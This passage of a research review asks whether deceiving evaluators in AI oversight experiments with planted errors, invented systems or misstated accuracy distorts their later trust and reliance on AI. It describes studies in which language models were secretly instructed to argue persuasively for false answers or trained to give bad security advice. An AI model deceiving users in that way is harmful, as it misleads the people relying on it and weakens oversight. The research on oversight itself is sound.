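# Does deceiving human evaluators in AI oversight experiments distort their later trust in AI?

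## How and why oversight experiments deceive evaluators

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check what AI systems produce, and correct it or refuse to act on it when it is wrong. Examples include a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray alongside a program's assessment of it, and an engineer who reviews code that a language model wrote. An *evaluator* is someone who judges an AI system's outputs or decides whether to act on them. To measure how well evaluators do this, researchers run *oversight experiments*, in which they show people AI outputs, some of them bad, and record how often people detect, correct or resist the bad ones.

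Many of these experiments deceive their participants. Researchers write the outputs themselves, alter the outputs of a real system, or secretly instruct a model to mislead, and then present the result, a *fake output*, as the system's ordinary work. Researchers who reveal the truth do so in a *debriefing*, a conversation or message after the task that explains what was false and why.

An evaluator who has spent an hour with a system designed to be wrong may return to a job that involves a real AI system. The experiment could change that person's *trust*, meaning their expectation that an AI system will perform well or act honestly. It could also change their *reliance*, meaning whether they accept, check or reject an output. The change could lead to overreliance, which means accepting outputs they should check or reject, or to underreliance, which means checking or rejecting outputs they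 should accept. Nobody appears to have followed deceived evaluators into later work with a real AI system of known accuracy, so any answer has to draw on related research and start from what these experiments lead people to believe.

### Why researchers fake the outputs

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. The workers received suggestions from what seemed to be an AI, but the researchers had trained no model. They simulated the suggestions because they wanted "control over the type and prevalence of error". The simulated system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Each time it erred, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and recommended replacing the second-largest source, which contained few.

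On the questions the AI got wrong, participants who worked without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for participants who saw its wrong suggestion with an explanation. Both groups answered the same questions, so the gap measures the harm done by the bad advice, not the difficulty of the questions.

Researchers can also control what kind of errors the AI makes. Kashiwagi, Toyoura and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists’ judgments in glaucoma*, gave 45 ophthalmologists a "mimic AI" that graded photographs of the eye. It was wrong on 30% of them, always by one step of severity, so it might call a mild case moderate but never severe. A real grading program would be unlikely to make such uniform errors.

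Another reason to plant errors is that real ones can be rare. If a system errs once in 200 cases, an evaluator would have to read 2,400 cases, on average, to see a dozen errors, and nearly all the data would come from people agreeing with correct advice. Planting errors reduces the number of cases to one that a busy doctor will be willing to review.

Some researchers want to build up trust before they test it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

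Another reason for deception is the cost of building a real AI system. Collins (2026), in *The AI behind the curtain*, a critical essay on deception in human-AI experiments, observes that economists usually avoid this problem by training a small statistical model on public data. Such models tend to outperform people by a wide margin, so participants do best by handing over the decision, which leaves little collaboration to study. Richer tasks used to need systems that most research teams could not build. Collins points out that language models have weakened this excuse for deception, since one can now serve as the AI in almost any experiment.

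Researchers cannot predict when a real model will make a mistake, so some add errors to its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Half of its 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations on six written cases, while the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic accuracy and the second 73.3%, although all of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Akhtar and colleagues (2025), who registered the trial as *Trust or Verify?*, needed to know where the errors were so that they could precisely measure automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions.

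### Four ways to deceive an evaluator

The false belief differs with the method, and any lasting effect would probably differ with it.

The meal experiment used an *invented AI*, a system that does not exist. In one version, participants watched a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, although nothing was being processed. The estimates of flavour similarity on the display did come from a real database of flavour molecules. But a participant who never learned the truth would leave believing that food-recognition software is right about three times in four, a figure the researchers chose.

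*Misstated accuracy* requires a real system. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether a student would pass a class, using ten facts about the student. They told 47 participants that the model was 85% accurate. This was true only of the 15 practice trials, which the researchers had selected to make it true. The model's accuracy was 70.8% across the full training data and 66.5% on fresh data. In the 36 test trials that followed, the researchers reversed eight correct predictions, so only 21 of the 36 predictions participants saw (58.3%) were correct.

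Participants could therefore form one of two opposite false beliefs. Those who still believed the announced accuracy would overrate the model, while those who counted its mistakes during the test would underrate it, because the researchers had introduced eight of the 15. Many participants did notice something wrong. With 25 seconds per trial, they disagreed with 67% of the reversed predictions. Rastogi and colleagues defended the gap between stated and true accuracy as realistic, since a model often does worse on new data than on its training data. Collins objects that the study was meant to measure an irrational pull towards the AI's answer, but that people who have just watched a system score 85% have good reason to follow it.

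In a *secretly misled model* experiment, a real AI system writes the text, but researchers steer it to the wrong answer. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3, an early large language model, complete the phrase "This is true because" for false headlines and "This is false because" for true ones. They checked and selected the results, then showed them to 589 people as feedback from an AI system. On a five-point scale, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32.

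Before the task, participants read that the researchers would ask about their attitudes towards information and AI systems. Afterwards they read, "Some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive." The sentence is accurate, but it leaves out who arranged the deception. A participant could easily conclude that chatbots deceive people of their own accord, in which case the disclosure itself would have created a false belief about AI.

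The Pakistani trial is close to this kind. Physicians saw planted errors among the recommendations of a named commercial product that they could use again the same evening.

A *false label of authorship* changes only the stated source of the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The first group therefore credited or blamed an AI for people's work. Collins mentions a similar deception in conversation by Khadpe and colleagues (2020), who had human workers play the part of chatbots.

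In the X-ray study, radiologists rated the same advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not affect the accuracy of their final diagnoses. Their stated opinion of AI changed without a change in how much they relied on the advice, so a questionnaire about trust may not predict what people will do.

### What doctors heard before and after

Doctors who take part in these studies often return to workplaces that use real AI. Around a third of the radiologists in a 2020 survey by the American College of Radiology already used it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) cites that survey and records in unusual detail what the researchers told the doctors in their own experiment.

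The experimenter said the study's purpose was to compare several AI programs for chest radiography. Six radiologists would read X-rays on four occasions, first unaided and then with a different program each time. They were told that each program scored above 0.85 on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and that two members of the team would compare their performance with that of the other readers.

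Atalay, a thoracic radiologist, had chosen every verdict by hand, and no program existed. The 90 films and their verdicts were the same on all four occasions. Twelve of the verdicts were wrong: eight marked healthy patients as abnormal and four marked cancers as normal. Nobody planned to compare the readers' performance. The accuracy figure was true, though, because the handmade verdicts scored 0.87.

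Working alone, the radiologists missed the four cancers 2.7% of the time. When the screen showed a false "normal," they missed the cancers between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time, depending on how the researchers presented the verdict. For the eight healthy patients, the false alarm rate rose from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%.

After the last session, the team debriefed the six radiologists and explained all the deception. One of them had not fully believed the cover story and had guessed that the experimenter might be interested in the radiologists' own behaviour, so the team excluded that person's results. The participants' initials match those of six of the paper's nine authors, so the deceived radiologists seem to have become co-authors. Bernstein and colleagues recorded the decisions about follow-up scans and the confidence ratings before the debriefing, and did not measure how the radiologists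 treated AI afterwards.

Other clinical teams have debriefed participants less thoroughly. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with general practitioners, researchers presented the task as a simulation to assess the doctors' agreement with an AI system that diagnosed skin lesions. Afterwards, they emailed each doctor to explain that the diagnoses had not always been accurate and that the study had been about performance with both good and bad advice. Any study that debriefs participants by email raises the question of whether an email corrects as much as a conversation does.

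### Where deception begins

Experimental economists have argued about this boundary for decades, because their journals generally refuse papers whose experiments deceive participants. Most agree that telling participants something false is deception, and many hold that leaving information out is not. Some practices fall between the two, and no simple rule settles whether they are deceptive. *What is considered deception in experimental economics?* (Charness, Samek and van de Ven, 2021) asked 756 researchers and 445 students who had signed up for economics experiments to rate seven of these practices. None of the seven involves AI, but three have close counterparts in oversight experiments.

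Collins describes a study by Logg and colleagues (2019) in which participants read that an algorithm had estimated how attractive somebody was. The "algorithm" was the average of 48 people's guesses. The wording was literally true, and Logg and colleagues regarded it as a way to avoid deception. Collins is unconvinced, because most readers would picture something far more sophisticated than an average.

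| Practice in the survey | Nearest counterpart with AI | Researchers' rating (1–7) | Students' rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed actors, or computers that follow a script | An invented AI | 5.33 | 4.20 |
| Wording that the researcher expects people to misread | Calling an average an algorithm | 4.78 | 4.30 |
| An unrepresentative sample, not described as one | Practice trials picked to make an accuracy figure true | 3.76 | 3.86 |

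Researchers rated the use of scripted actors and computers the most deceptive of the seven practices. When Charness and colleagues asked how appropriate this practice would be if the question mattered and no other method could answer it, researchers gave it 3.88 out of 7, while students, who are the ones deceived, gave it 5.29. Students who resent deception may, however, be less likely to answer a survey from the laboratory.

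These ratings measure disapproval. For the question of later trust, it is more useful to ask whether the researchers have given the evaluator a false belief about an AI system. This narrower test makes some awkward cases easier to judge.

In a debate experiment, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. A judge who knows that one side is defending a falsehood is not mistaken about what is on the screen, since lying is part of the rules, as bluffing is in poker. The judge may well conclude that AI systems can lie fluently, but that is a fair description of how these systems behave when assigned the wrong side.

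Researchers give a code reviewer a *forewarning* when they say in advance that some of the bugs are planted. This keeps the reviewer from believing that everything on the screen is the model's ordinary work. But if the researchers have planted a bug in every third file and say only that there are "some", the reviewer can still overestimate how often the model errs. Telling the reviewer the planted rate would fix this but make the task somewhat less realistic.

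Under general consent, a participant signs a form stating that the study could involve deception, without learning what the deception is. The signature matters ethically, but the participant still believes the fake outputs are real, so by this test the study deceives. The form may also make people suspicious. Collins mentions Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which tested whether people would go along with a group's wrong answer. Participants who suspected a trick conformed less.

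Finally, a real model can mislead people without any deception by researchers. When physicians received ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations, any mistakes they saw were the model's own. A physician who believed a confident wrong answer and later trusted the model less would be responding to genuine evidence. But researchers can misrepresent a system's accuracy without altering its output, for example by showing evaluators the twenty worst answers out of a thousand without saying so. Rastogi and colleagues did the opposite, selecting practice trials that made their system look more accurate than it was.

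### The worry as four premises

The claim that deceptive experiments spoil later oversight is a chain, and it needs every link:

1. Evaluators form views about AI from fake outputs.
2. Those views survive the debriefing.
3. They carry over to other AI systems.
4. The carry-over makes later reliance worse.

The experiments above support part of the first claim. Fake outputs clearly change what people decide during the task, but the experiments do not establish that they change people's general view of AI. Many evaluators never notice that anything is wrong. In the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. The advice probably looked sound to these physicians throughout. They would learn otherwise only if somebody debriefed them, so any distrust of AI would begin at the debriefing, which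 is supposed to undo the harm.

The second claim depends on what psychologists call *belief perseverance*, in which people keep a belief after learning that the evidence for it was false. The strength of this effect may depend on the kind of deception. Participants who learn that there was no AI lose the whole basis for their opinion of the meal-recognition system, whereas those who learn that some of the feedback was deceptive still have a reason to be wary, because the model was real.

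Carry-over to other systems, or *spillover*, also requires more generalisation in some experiments than in others. A made-up food recogniser resembles few tools that people use at work, whereas errors planted in ChatGPT-4o involve a system people already use. Spillover of trust is also different from continuing to make an AI's mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified tissue samples with a biased AI and then without it, and the researchers checked whether they kept making its mistakes. Someone who does so has learned something wrong about tissue, but may trust AI as much as before.

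A change in trust is harmful if it leaves trust less well calibrated, meaning that it matches the system's reliability less closely. A fall in trust can therefore help a person who used to accept everything, but it can also do harm. The ophthalmologists in the glaucoma study graded 48.4% of photographs correctly alone and 59.6% with an AI helper that was wrong on 30% of them, although some of the gain may have come from seeing the photographs a second time. A doctor who left that study determined to ignore AI could do worse with a similar tool than a doctor whose trust had not changed.

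Deception could also distort evaluators' later behaviour without changing their opinions about AI. A debriefed evaluator knows that researchers lied. In the next study, this person may doubt the instructions, suspect that a stated accuracy of 90% is a trick, and check every output. The data would then show underreliance on AI, although the cause was reduced trust in experimenters. Collins raises this possibility for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where many workers spend their days on studies like these, but does not claim to know how large the effect is.

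The economists' survey suggests that suspicion may spread between laboratories. All the students came from laboratories that ban deception, yet only 21% thought their own laboratory never used it. Students who had taken part in more experiments elsewhere tended to suspect their own laboratory of more deception, but the correlation is weak (0.11), and Charness and colleagues caution against treating it as causal.

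## What calibrated trust is and whether people reach it

Judging whether a deceptive experiment has damaged someone's trust in AI requires knowing how much trust that person should have had. Someone who expects a program to be right nine times in ten has good *trust calibration* if it is right that often, but trusts it too much if it is right only six times in ten.

### Why a questionnaire score is not enough

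Researchers commonly measure trust by asking people to rate it, say from 1 to 5. If the average rating falls from 4 to 3 after an experiment with fake outputs, the experiment may have damaged well-placed trust or corrected excessive trust. We can't tell which from the ratings, because a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

Trust ratings also differ from behaviour. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured how well people's reliance on AI matched the quality of its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone can distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them. They call reliance appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI, so some of the evidence on calibration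 comes from people using invented systems.

Counting how often people accept an AI's outputs does not solve the problem either. Suppose 80 of 100 outputs are right and 20 are wrong. One evaluator accepts the 80 right ones and rejects the rest. Another accepts all 20 wrong ones and 60 of the right ones. Both have accepted 80% of the outputs of a system that is right 80% of the time, but the first has made no errors and the second has made 40, the most possible at that acceptance rate.

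Researchers therefore need to measure the share of right outputs that an evaluator accepts, ideally 100%, and the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, ideally 0%. An evaluator who used to accept 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, and now accepts 75% and 40%, has become more suspicious of all outputs. If the new figures are 93% and 30%, the evaluator has become better at spotting errors. Trust ratings might fall by the same amount in both cases, so researchers who relied on them alone could miss the difference.

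A more detailed method asks people for their own answer before they see the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme with four outcomes, which covers the cases where only the person or only the AI is right.

| | Person right at first, AI wrong | Person wrong at first, AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Person keeps the first answer | Correct self-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
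| Person switches to the AI's answer | Overreliance | Correct reliance on AI |

Results can look good on this measure. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams with two AI helpers gave up a correct answer for an incorrect one only 1.7% of the time, and they more often made the mistake of ignoring good advice. But when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time. A low average error rate can therefore hide a higher rate in the cases that matter most for oversight, where people see no sign of a problem on the screen.

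*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers look only at whether a person makes better decisions with an AI than alone. The ophthalmologists who did better with a fake grading program would pass this test. They could have passed it while accepting many of the program's wrong grades, as long as the right grades helped them more than the wrong ones hurt.

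The timing of trust ratings also matters. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice, revised their decision, and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then rated their trust from 0 to 10 before the next problem. Ratings after each problem let researchers link each change in trust to the event before it, whereas a single rating at the end combines the effects of the whole session.

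### When checking is worth the cost

An evaluator who receives an output can accept it or check it. Let *p* be the chance that the output is right, *c* the cost of a check that catches every error, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong output. Accepting without a check costs nothing if the output is right and *L* if it is wrong, so on average it costs (1 − *p*)*L*. Checking always costs *c*. The evaluator should check when

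*c* < (1 − *p*)*L*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*.

If missing an error is four times as bad as having to check an output, the threshold is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The evaluator should check a system's outputs if the system is right less than 75% of the time and accept them if it is right more often.

But evaluators do not know *p*. They act on what they believe it to be, and an experiment with fake outputs might change that belief. Here are two evaluators who both trust AI less after an experiment:

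| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that an output is right | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Belief before the experiment | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Belief after the experiment | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Change in behaviour | From accepting to checking | From accepting to checking |
| Average cost per output before | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average cost per output after | 1 | 1 |

Both evaluators start to check everything, at a cost of 1 per output. Evaluator A avoids errors that would have cost 0.8 and is worse off, while Evaluator B avoids errors that would have cost 1.2 and is better off. Trust fell for both, and further for B, so neither the direction nor the size of the change shows who was harmed.

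Some changes in trust don't affect decisions. If B's belief had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, B would still have accepted everything and incurred a loss of 1.2. A questionnaire would have recorded a substantial drop in trust, but B would have been just as overreliant as before.

If the loss from a missed error is 100 instead of 4, the threshold for accepting outputs unchecked rises to 0.99. An evaluator should then check a system that is right 98% of the time, so a person who wrongly believes it is right only 70% of the time will still make the correct choice. Excessive distrust is therefore most wasteful in routine work, where errors do too little harm to justify checking every output.

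The rule assumes that a check catches every error. If it catches only half, it prevents half as much loss, and the threshold in the original example drops from 0.75 to 0.50. The rule also treats all outputs alike, although evaluators can often tell which ones are risky. Suppose half of a system's outputs are right 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time. The average is 80%, so an evaluator who cannot tell them apart should accept everything, for an average loss of 0.8. One who can tell them apart should check only the riskier half, which reduces the average loss to 0.6. An experiment could create this benefit by teaching evaluators what errors look like, but would remove it if it made them equally suspicious of every output.

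### Whether people notice that an adviser is always wrong

The worry depends first on evaluators forming views about AI from fake outputs. The best evidence on this is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments on how people respond to an adviser's record.

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of them with an adviser in a chat window, and could change their answer after each conversation. In most cases the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. Participants did not know about this instruction, but the consent form said that the study involved some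 deception, and the study instructions warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers measured how often participants switched to its answer. They also varied *feedback*, which here means telling participants the correct answer after each conversation.

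| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Switched: adviser always right before | Switched: right half the time | Switched: always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: language model | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: language model | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
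| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the last conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about. People who are unsure are easy to sway, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. The adviser's record made no difference without feedback. With feedback, participants became more cautious about an adviser that had been wrong all four times, though 61% still took its advice.

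The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and in the last conversation the adviser argued against the correct answer that the participant had been most confident about. With feedback, the previously helpful adviser talked 67% of participants out of their correct answer, compared with 21% for the adviser that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

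False arguments persuaded the students less often than correct ones. During the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation they trusted both advisers equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

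In the fourth experiment, with adults recruited online, the language model won 83% of the first conversations in which it disagreed with someone, compared with 50% for human advisers. The researchers concluded that trust in language models starts high, rather than building gradually, and that people lose it only when they see evidence of failure.

This matters for any oversight experiment that does not tell evaluators the right answers during the task. An evaluator who sees a series of fake errors without feedback will probably leave the task with about as much trust as before. That is a bad outcome if the evaluator will go on to use the same system. But fake errors are not evidence about real AI, so an evaluator who learned nothing from them has not been misled about it. Any distrust would begin at the debriefing, as it would for the physicians who accepted all the wrong X-ray advice.

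The premise is stronger for experiments with feedback, because their participants form a view of the adviser from outputs that researchers arranged. They act on that view within minutes, since conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average.

Even so, their view of what went wrong may be vague. In the first experiment, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to mislead. For the adviser that was always wrong, the average ratings were nearly equal, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. These explanations have different consequences for later trust, because a model's mistakes suggest that similar models may make them too, whereas errors made by a model that researchers told to argue for falsehoods show little about how often an ordinary model is wrong.

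After the exit survey, Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for set positions, and gave them the correct answers to all the questions. They did not measure trust again, so the experiments cannot show how this disclosure affected it. Other reasons for caution are that three of the four experiments used students from one university and that nobody earned more for correct answers. Feedback was also either immediate and authoritative or absent, whereas feedback at work can fall in between, as when an engineer's code fails a test a week later.

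In some fields, people trust AI too little from the start. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, gave 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious lie detector that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants followed the more accurate version more closely, as they should have. But the more confident a verdict was, the further they departed from it, especially when the verdict was that someone had lied. Their changes either worsened the detector's performance or did not improve it. Loconte and colleagues attribute this partly to people overestimating their own ability to detect lies, and suggest that reluctance to accuse someone may also have contributed. Losing trust in AI would harm people like these more than it would harm the students who followed a bad adviser.

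### Following advice that one doubts

Even people who sense a problem may follow bad advice, as a small study of a cybersecurity chatbot illustrates. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people that they were testing a new chatbot. The participants had to set up a laptop for working from home, with a password, a firewall, antivirus software, disk encryption and an automatic screen lock.

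For the first three tasks, the chatbot ran on a model that gave sound advice. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched it to a model they had trained to give bad advice. For example, it told people to use passwords of three or four letters, or to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection but is bad practice. The order of the tasks varied, so different people got bad advice on different subjects.

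Trust fell when the chatbot switched from sound to misleading advice. The researchers classified participants as trusting it in 34 of 42 task ratings before the switch and 11 of 28 after. No participant reported suspecting the deception before the researchers revealed it. Most participants given bad advice about the screen lock recognised it as bad because they could see the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked. They were much less certain about firewall ports.

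Participants often followed advice they distrusted. One followed the firewall instructions despite having "little confidence in their correctness". Another wanted better reasons for the password advice and did not get them, but still made a password from a person's name and a pet's name. Lit and colleagues report that participants completed 16 of the 30 tasks using bad advice, but also that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make 20 tasks. The exact rate is therefore unclear.

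Participants followed advice they distrusted partly because they had no internet access and had to get all their information from the chatbot. Those who knew nothing about firewalls could not properly check the advice, so they had to choose between doubtful advice and none. The study therefore probably overstates how often people would follow advice they distrust if they could look it up.

The way the researchers classified trust also makes trust and behaviour look more closely related than they are. When a participant gave a middle rating of 3 out of 5, the researchers used the person's comments, chat logs and actions to decide whether they had trusted the chatbot, so the measure of trust partly depended on behaviour. This makes it more notable that so many participants complied while distrusting the chatbot.

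Participants also judged the chatbot by whether its directions through the Windows menus worked, which was easy to see. These directions were usually accurate even when the advice itself was harmful. One person's trust rating rose from 2 to 3 on a task where the chatbot said to disable the screen lock, apparently because it gave correct directions to the setting. Evaluators who see fake outputs may therefore form a view of the AI that has little to do with the errors the researchers planted.

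At the end of the session, the researchers revealed the switch and gave a presentation on correct security practice, but did not ask about trust again.

### How trust falls and recovers after a visible error

People react differently when they can see that an AI has failed. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. Participants saw a question, a simulated AI's answer and its confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

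Each participant played 60 rounds. The simulated AI was normally right 70% of the time and showed higher confidence when it was right. In one group, it gave five wrong answers in a row with high confidence, in rounds 11 to 15, then returned to normal for the last 45 rounds. This group bet about 5 cents per round on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw these errors. They also earned less after the errors, about 4.0 cents per round compared with 5.2 in the other group.

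Those earnings are stronger evidence than a trust rating. The system had returned to its former reliability, but people lost money because they no longer knew how much to trust it. Their caution was still reasonable, since nobody had told them the fault was over, and a system that had been confidently wrong five times in a row might be so again.

Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. One error lowered later bets by 0.5 cents, which could have been chance. Three errors lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, but seven or nine lowered them no further. In the last 20 rounds, people who had seen five errors were again almost as good at judging whether the AI was right as people who had seen none (90% correct against 92%), but they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8).

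Trust ratings also recover slowly. Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025), in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*, showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error in the third. Trust in the model dropped at once and recovered far more slowly than ratings of each answer's reliability. The researchers tried confidence scores, explanations of what the system could do, and giving users more control, but found no difference in how trust recovered across the three. Some participants expressed lasting distrust even though the later answers were accurate.

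*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback on results generally increased trust over time, because the system was usually accurate. But when someone trusted the AI and did worse as a result, both trust and performance dropped on the next task. This second finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs confirmation. Pareek et al. (2024) add that better accuracy often doesn't fully restore trust, and can help only if users are able to notice the improvement. A specialist might notice it after a few cases, but a beginner might never notice it.

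Outside the laboratory, many people seem more forgiving. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 ChatGPT users who had noticed false or misleading answers. Afterwards 54.1% carried on as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped. The survey probably understates how many people give up, because it included only those who had used ChatGPT in the past six months. It also counted oversimplified answers as deceptive. These were the most common complaint, and they give users less reason to leave than a confident error that loses them money.

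Researchers disagree about whether early or late errors reduce trust more. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to imagine themselves as military operators or social media moderators and view 14 images with a simulated AI's verdicts. In most groups, one verdict was a false alarm, which came first, last or somewhere in between. Trust was lowest when a serious error came last, at 2.72 out of 5, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. The differences between individual conditions were statistically significant only in the military setting.

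Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, a short project summary, reports the opposite, that users lose more trust when errors come early and tend to forgive later ones. A student conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports that late errors lead to lower trust ratings, as Freel and colleagues found, but make no difference to how far people followed the AI's advice. The abstract is thin evidence, but it is another case in which ratings changed and reliance did not.

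Part of the disagreement may come from when researchers measure trust. Freel and colleagues asked about it only once, after the last image. By then, participants who saw the error first had seen 13 correct verdicts after it, while those who saw it last had seen none. An error on the first image could look worse if researchers asked about trust immediately afterward, because the AI's record would then be zero out of one, compared with 13 out of 14 after an error on the last image.

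In an experiment with fake outputs, participants usually get the worst news about the system at the end, in the debriefing, when they learn about all the errors at once and have no chance to watch the system do well afterwards. If serious late errors do the most damage to trust, this is a bad time to learn about them. But while players who saw the bad run in the betting game had good reason to treat the errors as part of the system's record, a debriefed evaluator learns that researchers planted the errors and that they should not count against real AI. Whether this knowledge restores the evaluator's earlier trust depends on how strong belief perseverance is.

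## Why beliefs outlast the evidence for them

In a debriefing, researchers tell evaluators that they planted the errors the evaluators saw. An evaluator who thought less of AI only because of those errors should then return to their earlier opinion. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people's opinions often return only part of the way. Their experiments did not involve AI, and most concerned what people believe about themselves or about another person. Each experiment's relevance to evaluators depends on which belief about AI its result resembles.

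### False scores on a test

The founding experiments used false test scores. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, asked 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, all female, to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. This unfamiliar task supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each participant that she had succeeded or failed, regardless of her answers.

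Some participants then received an *outcome debriefing*, in which they learned only that their results were false and that the researchers had fixed these results at random in advance. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that they understood and accepted this, but the false results still strongly influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. Other participants received a *process debriefing*, which also explained how false information can continue to shape beliefs after it is withdrawn. This generally eliminated their mistaken views of themselves.

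In one of the two experiments, onlookers watched participants receive their results and overheard the debriefing. After an outcome debriefing, the onlookers also continued to judge participants by the false results. Ross and colleagues report that process debriefing succeeded for participants' views of themselves, but they don't report the same success for onlookers' views of participants.

An evaluator judging an AI system is much like these onlookers, because both are judging an ability that is not their own. The comparison is imperfect because onlookers have good reason to expect a person's skill to be about the same next week, while an evaluator may be using a different model by then, or may learn in the debriefing that there was never an AI at all.

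The participants' views of themselves resemble evaluators' beliefs about how good they are at catching errors. Suppose an evaluator learns at the end of a session that they missed 15 of 25 planted errors. Unlike the scores for the suicide notes, this score is accurate. But if the planted errors were subtler than a real system's, it is a poor guide to how the evaluator performs at work. An evaluator who loses confidence in their own judgement may accept more of a real system's outputs without changing their opinion of AI.

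### A theory based on two firefighters

An opinion about one person's skill at one task is narrow. An evaluator would need a broader belief, such as a theory that AI systems tend to fail on rare cases, for trust in one AI system to affect trust in another. Anderson and colleagues tested whether people keep such theories when they lose the evidence for them.

In one experiment, Stanford students read two short case studies, one of a successful firefighter and one of an unsuccessful one. Each included the firefighter's answers to five questions from a test in which people choose between a risky and a cautious option. The successful firefighter preferred risks in the version given to half of the students and caution in the version given to the rest. The students worked out the pattern, and some wrote a page explaining it.

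Students in the debriefed groups then read that the researchers had made up the evidence, assigned them to one pattern or the other at random, and did not know the true relationship. Finally, all the students anonymously answered questions about real firefighters. The researchers urged the debriefed students to rely on their own beliefs rather than the invented cases.

One experiment had six groups of ten students. The table shows the gap between the two sets of students, depending on whether they had been debriefed and whether they had written an explanation first. The percentages show how much of the original gap remained. If debriefing removed all the influence of the case studies, the gap should be close to zero.

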